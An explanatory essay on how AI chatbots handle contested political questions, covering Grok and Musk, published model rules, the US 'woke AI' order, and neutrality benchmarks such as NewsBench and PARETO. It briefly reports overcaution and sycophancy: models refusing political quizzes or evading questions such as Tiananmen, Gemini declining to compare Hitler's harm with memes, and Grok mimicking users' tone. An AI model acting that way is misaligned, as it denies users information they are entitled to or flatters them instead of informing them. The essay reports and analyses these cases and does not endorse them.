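Grok contradicts Musk too often to be simply repeating his views. After a gunman killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025, Musk cited the attack as proof that "the far left is murderously violent". According to Fast Company (2025), Grok told users that evidence did not support this, and in some replies stated directly that Musk was wrong. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Grok was still criticising Musk in November 2026, over his friendly contact on X with a man the article describes as a Nazi. Grok's users lean Republican, and many are disappointed that it more often finds fault with Republicans' posts.

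The philosopher Dan Williams, whose essay Hvylya summarises, argues that Grok keeps converging on the same answers as its competitors, in line with expert opinion, despite Musk's efforts. PsyPost describes a study that found Grok's judgements similar to those of other leading models. A plausible reason is that AI companies train their models on much of the same text. If so, an owner who wants different conclusions on a few subjects has to work against most of what the model has learned, which would help explain why some of Grok's answers moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

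Some of the evidence for independence is weaker than it looks. Rumpf, writing for Mediaite, quotes Grok's statement to a user that xAI "has tried tweaking my responses" about Musk but that it sticks to the evidence. A model's statements about what its company has done to it are unreliable, and Grok may only have been repeating news about the February instruction. Alt News, an Indian fact-checker, found that Grok almost always mimics a user's tone and language, so a user who plainly wants an attack on Musk may be more likely to get one.

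The contradictions show that Musk has not made Grok agree with him on everything, but not that anything would stop him from trying again. Readers can reasonably credit a newspaper for printing harsh articles about its owner for years and still want to know whether he can replace the editor at any time. A stricter test would compare Grok with other models on claims in which Musk has a personal stake, before and after each change. The published prompts allow part of that comparison, as the *Times* showed, but xAI can also retrain the model, and the published prompts would not show that.

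## How AI companies and the US government define even-handedness

While xAI was revising Grok's short instructions, other companies published much longer rules on how their models should handle contested claims. In July 2025 the US government added a definition of neutrality for the models it buys. The companies and the government all want models to be accurate about facts and to stay out of disputes about values, but many questions involve both. Researchers who test the models separate facts from values in different ways, which is one reason their rankings conflict. Grok was one of the most left-leaning models in one study and the only right-leaning one in another.

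### What the published rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out how the company's models should behave and includes sample answers labelled as compliant or as violations. A model asked a factual question, such as whether the earth is flat, should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural views "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so a model must clearly answer that slavery and genocide are wrong.

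OpenAI also gives sample replies for when users ask for the model's opinion. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model may reply that it has no opinion but can describe several views. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it can flip an imaginary coin.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company calls "the final authority" on its vision for Claude. It compares Claude to a judge or a civil servant, who serves people on every side and generally keeps political opinions private. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even to people who won't like it.

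The two companies differ most on the model's own opinions. In OpenAI's sample answers, the model says it has none, while Anthropic lets Claude admit that it has a view and decline to share it. Anthropic's approach seems more honest. When Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes, most chose answers after one or two nudges, and the answers tended to lean left. Users would not expect that from a model that had told them it has no opinions. But if they learn that Claude has an undisclosed view on abortion, they may look for it in everything else Claude writes on the subject.

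Other companies have published shorter statements. Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should offer a range of views on contested subjects unless the user wants a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue. xAI's July 2025 instructions allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a nonpartisan one.

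OpenAI's rule on such demands is nearly the opposite of xAI's. Users can ask for an argument for any viewpoint, including that Stalin was a good leader, although OpenAI's sample answer to that request mentions the millions of deaths he caused. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can also instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the product's users may not know. Neutrality is therefore only the default, and the same model can give opposite answers to the same question in two apps.

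### Where the rules leave the decision open

OpenAI's main categories are factual questions, moral questions and matters of taste. "Is Israel committing genocide?" is a question of classification and doesn't fit any of them. A model that treated it as factual would lead with the UN commission and the genocide scholars, as Wikipedia's editors did. A model that treated it as moral would report who affirms and who rejects the charge, as Jimmy Wales wanted. Anthropic's rule fits somewhat better because it covers ambiguous evidence, but someone still has to decide who is informed enough for their disagreement to count.

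The exception for human rights raises a similar problem. Many opponents of abortion believe it kills someone with a right to life, and many supporters believe a ban violates the rights of women. Each side could claim that the exception requires the model to take its side. OpenAI lists euthanasia as an open question, though the Catholic Church teaches that it is a grave violation of human dignity.

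OpenAI is still right to make the exception, since an assistant that presented both sides of slavery would be worse than one that occasionally misjudged where the exception applies. But the exception is easy to apply to slavery mainly because almost nobody defends it now. In 1800 many respectable people did, and a model that followed respectable opinion would have presented both sides.

When a question has several sides, OpenAI wants the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Unlike Wikipedia's rule on due weight, this one doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, so acceptance and evidence can conflict. For example, many Americans believe in healing by prayer, but the best trials don't support it.

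Some of the sample answers separate evidence from belief quite well. In one, the model writes that major medical bodies have found no scientific validity in "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people, and adds that this criticism is not a condemnation of any religion. This lets a believer dispute the medical claim without having to defend her church.

OpenAI rejects silence as a form of neutrality. It argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", and its example of a violation is a model that evades a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The political economist Andrew Hall thinks that a neutral stance can also reinforce the status quo (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, an article for Stanford's business school). If a law is unjust, a calm summary of both sides does less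 to change it than an honest verdict would. OpenAI openly accepts some of this drawback, acknowledging that its models may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

The published rules are also only aims. *Claude’s new constitution* explains that Anthropic uses the text at several stages of training and publishes it so that people can see which behaviour the company intends. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that its models were following the rules better than before but had significant room to improve. In another study, which compared the rules with people's preferences, OpenAI called them "inherently underspecified", so different models may interpret them differently when asked to apply them. OpenAI also keeps revising the rules. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified in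 August 2026 how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in political questions.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model is a nonpartisan tool whose developers have not deliberately built in partisan judgments, unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order covers only federal purchases, but companies sell much the same models to everyone, so it could affect other users too.

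Some of the order's complaints are hard to dispute. In 2024 Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of Nazis and America's Founding Fathers, probably because Google had overcorrected for racial bias, as Brookings notes. An image that gives the Founding Fathers the wrong race is inaccurate whatever the viewer's politics. The order also cites a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's rules include nearly the same question, and the only answer they allow is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be okay.

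The definition of neutrality is more contentious. The order names one ideology that models must not favour, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it describes as including "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". It names no right-wing dogma. Brookings calls this definition broad and objects to conservative values "guised as neutrality".

The listed concepts also differ in kind. Unconscious bias is partly an empirical matter. Psychologists try to measure it with reaction-time tests but disagree about how well the results predict behaviour. Whether a pattern of unequal outcomes counts as systemic racism is mostly a question of classification. A civil servant who asks a model what researchers know about unconscious bias needs an answer that uses the concept, so the order's first principle may require using a concept that is suspect under its description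 of ideology.

A defender of the order could reply that its rule covers ideological dogmas in general and gives DEI only as an example. The choice of example is understandable, since most tests have found that the leading models lean left. Those findings explain why an administration would want the order, but they don't justify naming only one side's errors in it. If a Democratic president had defined ideological bias as including "Christian nationalism" and "climate denial", Republicans would have rightly rejected the definition.

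In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall (2025) makes the narrower criticism that the administration had not explained how to measure ideological bias or avoid censorship. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable use rules. Vendors also have to give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance set no score that a model has to reach, so in practice it mostly requires disclosure. This makes the order less intrusive than its language suggests, but each agency still has to decide what counts as a violation.

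Brookings found little sign that political pressure had changed the models by late 2025. Of the five mainstream chatbots it tested, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right since an earlier study.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* nevertheless links Anthropic's work on even-handedness to the administration's demands. It notes that Anthropic's training rewards answers that may mention respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The timing is consistent with that link, but Anthropic has not given the demands as its reason, and such a line would be a concession to conservatives only if Claude had no similar respect for liberal values.

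### How companies grade themselves

Anthropic published its test of even-handedness in November 2025. Researchers give a model two requests on the same subject, one from the left and one from the right, and Claude grades the answers by comparing them. The test contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics.

For example, one user might ask a model to argue that voters should have to show photo identification, and another might ask it to argue that they shouldn't. The model gives the first user three short points and a warning that voter impersonation is very rare. It gives the second a polished essay with no warning. Either answer might look acceptable alone, but the pair fails because the second user got a more persuasive answer and no caveat.

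The second argument also has a weak point. Economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons studied American elections from 2008 to 2018 and found that strict identification laws had no significant effect on turnout, although opponents often say these laws keep people from voting. An even-handed model could mention both weaknesses or leave both out. Leaving both out would treat users equally but inform them badly, so Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views. It also counts refusals.

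In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The top four scores are too close for their order to mean much.

The method tests symmetry well only on subjects where both sides have a reasonable case. If one user asks why vaccines cause autism and another asks why they don't, a model that writes two equally convincing essays has misled the first user. The researchers must therefore decide which disputes are open before writing the pairs.

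OpenAI described a different method in October 2025. It wrote roughly 500 questions, with each topic worded in several ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its models then scores each answer for five types of bias. The invented examples below illustrate these types using the dispute over voter identification.

| Type of bias | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | Presents a political opinion as its own | "I think these laws are racist." |
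| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one side where several are legitimate | Four paragraphs on turnout and one line on fraud |
| User escalation | Amplifies the user's political slant | "You're right, they're trying to steal the election." |
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's view beyond any factual disagreement | "That 'concern' about fraud is a talking point." |
| Political refusal | Declines without good reason | "I can't discuss election laws." |

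The scale can detect faults that paired requests may miss, since a model that flatters conservatives and liberals equally would still lose points for escalation. Two of the faults are hard to avoid at once, because agreeing with an angry user risks escalation and disagreeing risks invalidation. OpenAI's general rule is that the wording of a question should not change the facts in the answer, but it found in tests that emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, made answers more biased.

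OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most people are not asking ChatGPT about politics, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Brookings adds that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test and little detail about how it wrote the questions. Anthropic, by contrast, released its method as open source.

Hall objects to any test graded by a company's own model. If training has given the model a political slant, it may fail to detect the same slant in an answer. He and his colleagues also found that models' judgements of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. His third objection is that the public is unlikely to trust companies that mark their own work, however careful they are. Anthropic had other models, including GPT-5, repeat some of the grading, with broadly similar results. This partly answers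 the objection about undetected slant, but not the other two.

### What the public sees as slanted

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer used people as graders instead. According to Harrison, they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of them.

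OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. People rated the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek as close to neutral on average. When the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, Grok came out as the most left-leaning of the major models, and only Gemini had no noticeable slant.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated the answer left-leaning. Gemini's answer included arguments from both sides and the fact that the states disagree. The raters considered an answer from Amazon's model fairly right-leaning.

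When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them. Republicans and Democrats each somewhat preferred answers that leaned their way, but both rated unslanted answers highest for quality. This suggests that people on both sides would accept an even-handed default, at least on policy questions.

But perceived slant has two limits as a measure. People can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, and Hall himself warns that what users consider neutral may not be accurate. The scale is also centred on the American public of 2025. Every country in the European Union has abolished the death penalty, and many Europeans would see nothing especially left-wing in Alibaba's answer. As Larry Sanger points out, neutrality is always relative to a range of views, and here the raters' nationality set that range.

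### Experts and quizzes

For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals wrote the rules that define the standard. Specialists applied the rules to sample answers, and the researchers then adjusted AI judges until the judges applied the rules much as the specialists did. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, and Hall is also a co-author.

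The rules depend on what the user asks. If the user requests an argument for one side, a neutral model should supply it. If a question contains a false assumption, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If a question is about values, the model should balance the views. The company's full rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it distinguishes between these cases.

The experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral than about whether a claim was true, scoring 0.72 and 0.39 on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement. They had a flowchart for judging neutrality, while their disagreements about truth were mostly over how strictly to read a claim. For example, they could differ over whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" hold some view. Their agreement about neutrality therefore shows that they could follow the same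 instructions, but people who reject those instructions have little reason to accept the result.

In May 2026 the researchers tested four models on 3,135 questions, with web search available.

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Average source quality (out of 100) | Direction of slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | Left, 4.9 to 1 |
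| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | Left, 12.7 to 1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | Left, 15.5 to 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | Right, 4.2 to 1 |

The last column covers only the answers that failed the neutrality test and leaned clearly one way. Claude's ratio is three times Grok's, but Claude failed much less often. Based on the table's figures, at most about 17 per cent of all Claude's answers leaned left, while as many as 24 per cent of Grok's may have leaned right.

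The accuracy scores also need careful reading, because a single false claim fails a whole answer. Claude made about 17 checkable claims per answer and Gemini about 11, so Claude had more chances of including a false one. But length doesn't explain ChatGPT's lead, because it made more claims than Gemini and fewer than 1 per cent of them were false, compared with about 3 per cent of Gemini's. A more serious doubt is that GPT-5.5 was also part of the system that judged whether claims were true, and a model may be more likely to accept claims like its own. The system also tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted, but when a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of those rejections, 60 per cent were correct or at least debatable.

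The judgements about sources also involve taking positions. Wilde and colleagues mark down media under state control, a group in which they include Al Jazeera and Russia's RT, but exempt state-funded broadcasters they consider independent, such as the BBC. On Wikipedia, pro-Israeli editors complained, among other things, that their opponents kept Al Jazeera as a source. A Palestinian reader could object to NewsBench because it marks Al Jazeera down.

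Brookings gave seven chatbots two quizzes designed to place people on a political scale, the Political Compass Test and one from the Pew Research Center. Two of the chatbots came from conservative social media companies, Gab and Truth Social. Gab's chatbot gave conservative answers to almost everything, though it answered inconsistently on 42.5 per cent of the questions. Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, cited a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, yet its answers scored as liberal. The sources an answer cites are therefore weak evidence of its slant.

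### Why the tests disagree

Grok's results differ the most.

| Test | What it measures | Who judges | Grok's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Whether mirrored requests get equal treatment | Claude | 96 per cent even-handed |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | Slant of answers to policy questions | The American public | Second most left-leaning, later the most |
| Brookings, 2025 | Choices on political quizzes | The quizzes' scoring | Moved right on one quiz, "establishment liberal" on the other |
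| NewsBench, 2026 | Compliance with editorial rules | AI judges trained on experts' decisions | Least neutral of four, leaning right |

The results differ partly because xAI kept changing Grok, so the tests did not all examine the same model. NewsBench used a much later version than the others did. But even within Brookings' single round of testing, two quizzes placed Grok differently.

The type of question matters as much. In Anthropic's test, the user supplies the viewpoint, and the model passes if it helps both sides equally well. Westwood and his colleagues gave no viewpoint and looked at the default response. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolition to anyone who asks what the country should do. It would rightly do well on the first test and badly on the second.

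Testers also disagree about refusals. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer quizzes given by Brookings, which counts these refusals as a working safeguard. OpenAI's scale treats an unjustified political refusal as a form of bias. Refusing to choose sides on a quiz may be sensible, while refusing to explain the two sides would not be, but a test that simply counts refusals treats both the same way.

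Finally, each choice of judge has a different weakness. The public can mistake facts for slant, experts may share a professional outlook, and a model may share the faults of the models it grades. Hall warned in 2025 against an "expert"-driven monoculture about what counts as evidence or truth. NewsBench tries to avoid this by choosing experts with a range of viewpoints, but readers have to rely on the company's own account of how wide that range is.

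Gemini led Anthropic's test and NewsBench's neutrality scores, and the American public saw it as close to neutral. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence than any single score. Google has also had to correct Gemini for being too neutral. In February 2024, a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

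## Measuring neutrality by approval from both sides

Tests of Grok and its competitors conflict partly because each team of testers defined neutrality differently. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no definition could remove the problem, because an AI can't be completely neutral about politics. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that people would keep disagreeing about politics and asked whether opponents could approve of the same answer. In their 2026 study, Americans on opposite sides of 20 issues approved almost equally of short, balanced answers, though the study did not measure the answers' accuracy.

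### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why nobody can achieve it. Moderate opinions are political positions too, so the middle of the spectrum isn't neutral. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Even a rule of hearing every side assumes values such as tolerance, which some people reject. AI models also learn from text and ratings produced by people with political views.

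These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they don't show that every answer is equally biased. Fisher and colleagues agree, and they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality and compare them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what they see.

| Approximation | What the AI or its developer does | What it gives up |
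|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Gives related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labels the slant of an answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Treats all users and similar topics alike | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches each user's politics | Safety, fairness |
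| System transparency | Publishes the system's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different slants compete | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality seems to require the smallest trade-offs, but a model could achieve it by giving every user the same slanted answer. Reasonable pluralism is closest to Wikipedia's method and has the same difficulty deciding which views to include. When Fisher and colleagues asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted direct answers, but it presented several views 68.8 per cent of the time.

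### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a way to choose among answers that include several views. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side. Nobody has to agree with the whole answer. Stray compares this to a mediator who tries to favour everyone equally instead of favouring no one.

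Stray calls the idea a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but it is closer to Jimmy Wales's early hope for text that both sides could accept. Wikipedia's editors now follow reliable sources, whereas Stray would include a view because many people hold it, and let those people judge the result.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a mathematical form and tested it. For a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval of the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers first discard any answer that another one beats, meaning that one side prefers the other answer and the opposing side likes it at least as much. The remaining answers form the "Pareto frontier", on which neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling. From these, they choose the answer with the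 smallest gap:

maximum equal approval = the answer *y* on the frontier that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both sides if small changes in wording shift approval smoothly and each side likes some answers better than its opponents do. Researchers can test only a few answers, though, so they must choose the one with the smallest gap in approval.

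### The PARETO study

The researchers named their dataset PARETO. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty, and sorted participants into two sides on each issue by their answer to one survey question. A participant could therefore be on the liberal side about guns and the conservative side about school vouchers. Most gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers.

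The researchers collected ten questions on each issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Some were neutral, such as "Should Abortion be legal?", and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) each gave a default response of about 150 words. GPT also wrote two answers, one arguing for each side, and then combined them into a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended by summarizing the trade-offs. This produced eight answers to each of the 200 questions, or 1,600 in all.

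Each of the 7,434 participants read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and said how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0, a neutral reply as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. The scores were then averaged across all 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Does another answer beat it? |
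|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | No |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | No |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | No |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | No |

Grok's default answer has as small a gap as the balanced answer, but both sides liked the balanced answer better, so the first step eliminates Grok's. The balanced answer then has the smallest gap of those that remain. Without the first step, an answer that everyone hated equally could win.

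The researchers applied the rule to each issue separately. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, the default answers from GPT and Gemini on three each, and Claude's on two. The balanced answer still won on 12 when the researchers measured the gap as a ratio or chose the answer whose lower score was highest. Each type of answer received only about 186 ratings per issue, so chance may have decided some of the closer results.

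The word "approval" also overstates how participants felt. An average of 0.68 lies between a neutral reply and agreement. Even answers that argued for the opposing side averaged nearly 0.5, so participants were on the whole lukewarm about them rather than hostile.

The default answers of Claude, Gemini and Llama, like GPT's, pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so its leans cancelled out on average. A test of Grok could therefore find a lean in either direction, depending on which issues it included.

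### What balance costs

A balanced assistant is of little use if people abandon it for one that agrees with them. Conservatives' average approval fell from 0.74 for an answer on their own side to 0.68 for the balanced one, and liberals' fell from 0.75 to 0.69, a loss of about 8 per cent for each group. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment with a similar result. Participants trusted a balanced chatbot at least as much as one that agreed with them, and clearly more than one that opposed them.

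When asked whether an answer was "fair", PARETO's participants rated the balanced answer within 2 per cent of one that argued only for their own side. This is good news for balanced assistants, but it also means people can barely tell a fair answer from a favourable one, so approval from one side is very weak evidence of fairness.

Balance reduced approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may think it wrong to present the case for abortion respectfully, even if the presentation is accurate.

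Participants strongly disliked 4 per cent of the balanced answers, compared with 7 per cent of the default answers and 14 per cent of the one-sided answers. Complaints of false balance appeared in 10 per cent of the comments on disliked balanced answers and 6 per cent of the comments on disliked default answers. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

Far more of the comments on disliked balanced answers, 45 per cent, complained that the answer was one-sided or incomplete. The two sides had equal space, so this looks like the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Some may instead have thought that GPT gave weak arguments for their side, which can happen even when the space is equal.

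*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats "verdict avoidance" as a failure, meaning a long answer that describes both sides and ends by noting a continuing debate, without any assessment. PARETO's balanced answers would do worse by this standard, because they were written under instructions to summarise the trade-offs and not take a side. Those instructions seem right for the death penalty as a moral question, but a user who asks whether executions deter murder is better served by the evidence than by a summary of the debate.

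### Who counts as a side

Dividing people by their answers to one survey question gives exactly two sides, but many disputes have more. Stray and colleagues suggest finding them by grouping a population's opinions. Under the method they favour, an answer with room for *k* positions must represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. Each group included counts as much as a majority. With room for five positions, though, only groups that make up at least a fifth of the population are guaranteed inclusion, and most religious minorities in the United States are smaller than that.

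In a 2025 article, Stray takes the principle further and suggests that an AI should perhaps include the best arguments for a flat earth when its user believes in one, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth will be more convincing. Wikipedia's editors would call this false balance, but Stray bases it on respect for people rather than on the merits of their ideas.

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon has criticised formal equality more generally, arguing that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives small groups extra weight, that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. The last point is a reason for an AI company to be reluctant to decide who is oppressed, but it doesn't show that equal treatment is harmless.

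Seeking equal approval also favours whichever side rates more harshly. Suppose conservatives rated every answer 0.10 lower than they did. The balanced answer would then score 0.58 among conservatives and 0.69 on the other side, and the point where both sides' ratings were equal would move about two-fifths of the way towards the conservative argument. An organised group could do this deliberately if it knew that a company used such ratings to train a model. People who distrust AI could have the same effect without meaning to. In PARETO the two sides rated the balanced answer almost equally, so the problem did not arise, but participants had nothing to gain from strategic ratings.

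### Whether accuracy survives

The researchers chose policy questions that depend on values and left out purely factual disputes and religious doctrines. For example, they asked whether people favoured a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. Giving two sides equal space does the least harm on questions like these, so the success of the balanced answers may not extend to questions about vaccines or the age of the earth.

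Stray and colleagues nevertheless expect their rule to favour accuracy. People should object to an answer, and lower its score, if it contains a misleading argument for the other side or omits strong evidence for their own. The answer with the highest equal approval should therefore contain the best honest arguments for both sides. They add that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, including disagreements about which sources to trust. They leave the effect on accuracy for future studies to test.

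Their argument works only when the side harmed by an error can recognise it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent …* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it can. In the study, 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that leaned left or right, and they changed how much they trusted a headline even when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive. People who believe a false statement have no reason to give it a lower rating.

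The argument also fails when one side dislikes a true statement. X's bridging algorithm also requires approval from both sides before it shows a note, and accurate notes about Spencer Pratt's votes never appeared.

The comments in PARETO suggest that people did not like the balanced answers mainly for their factual accuracy. Of those who liked a default answer, 24 per cent praised its accuracy, compared with 13 per cent of those who liked a balanced one. The shares who praised the supporting evidence were 10 per cent and 3 per cent. A 150-word answer that must include two sides and a summary has little room for evidence.

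An example Stray gave in 2025 shows how both sides could approve of an answer that contains a factual error. He asked a very small model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and thought the best of its three answers was probably the one that listed arguments on both sides. He guessed that even the best possible answer might win only 20 per cent approval from each side. But the answer he preferred ended by saying that "genocide" is not a standard term in international law. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it. Supporters of Israel would have little reason to object to the error, and supporters of the Palestinians might miss it if the rest of the answer seemed fair.

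### Counting viewpoints instead

A rival measure counts how many reasonable viewpoints an answer includes, rather than whether people approve of it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) named this goal "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues turned it into a score. They asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on some of 60 questions, vote on one another's statements and rate how well eight models' answers represented their own perspective. Software then grouped people who had voted alike. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5, and the score is the share of viewpoints covered.

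On gun control, the software found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.66 on this version because a majority held one of its two viewpoints. Across all questions, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. All eight models' answers together would have covered only 69 per cent of the viewpoints.

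Models that people saw as more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison includes only seven models, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. But it makes sense, because a bland, centrist answer can avoid seeming slanted by leaving out people with strong opinions. The researchers also used an AI judge to estimate coverage scores for newer models, and Gemini 3 Pro came last with 0.19. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the most neutral answers in NewsBench.

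The coverage score can detect omissions that PARETO misses because it considers only two sides. On police funding, PARETO divides people into supporters and opponents, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues found 17 viewpoints. Some of those people may want both more police and more social workers, and neither of PARETO's paragraphs would represent their view.

But only about 60 people answered each question, so some "viewpoints" belonged to a single person. On diversity programmes, a viewpoint held by about 2 per cent of participants counted for a quarter of the unweighted score. Stray and colleagues add that an answer scores higher for every extra viewpoint it includes, even if the addition makes it too long to read or loses it another group's approval. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the result also depends on who proposed the viewpoints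 and who judged them defensible. Neither measure tests whether the content of an answer is true.

### One trusted source or several partisan ones

Stray and colleagues think neutrality matters because it lets people on all sides trust the same source. If liberals and conservatives each rely on an AI that the other side rejects, they may lose the shared information they need to settle other disagreements. They don't object to AI built for advocacy, but they think having some models that nearly everyone trusts is a public good. In PARETO, people who approved of an answer also tended to say they trusted the AI and would use it again.

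An alternative is Fisher and colleagues' "neutrality through diversity", in which AIs with different slants compete and users compare them, as readers can with newspapers. This avoids giving one company's idea of balance too much influence. But it works only if people compare the AIs, and users on X seem to choose by party instead. Republicans there are more likely to ask Grok for fact-checks, and Democrats are more likely to ask Perplexity. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warned that such choices could deepen polarisation.

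He and colleagues found that chatbots reduced trust in false headlines about equally well whichever side they seemed to be on. This favours diversity, because a partisan AI can correct its opponents if they consult it. Their finding about wrong verdicts also applies to an AI that everyone trusts, whose mistakes would mislead both sides at once. A few broadly trusted models from different companies would be safer than a single one, because users could notice when the models disagreed.

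Stray's best argument against relying on partisan AIs is that a company can decide its position on abortion, but its model will also face thousands of disputes that its designers never considered. He cites Emillie de Keulenaar's finding that models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depending on whether she asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A general rule for such cases is more practical than a list of approved positions.

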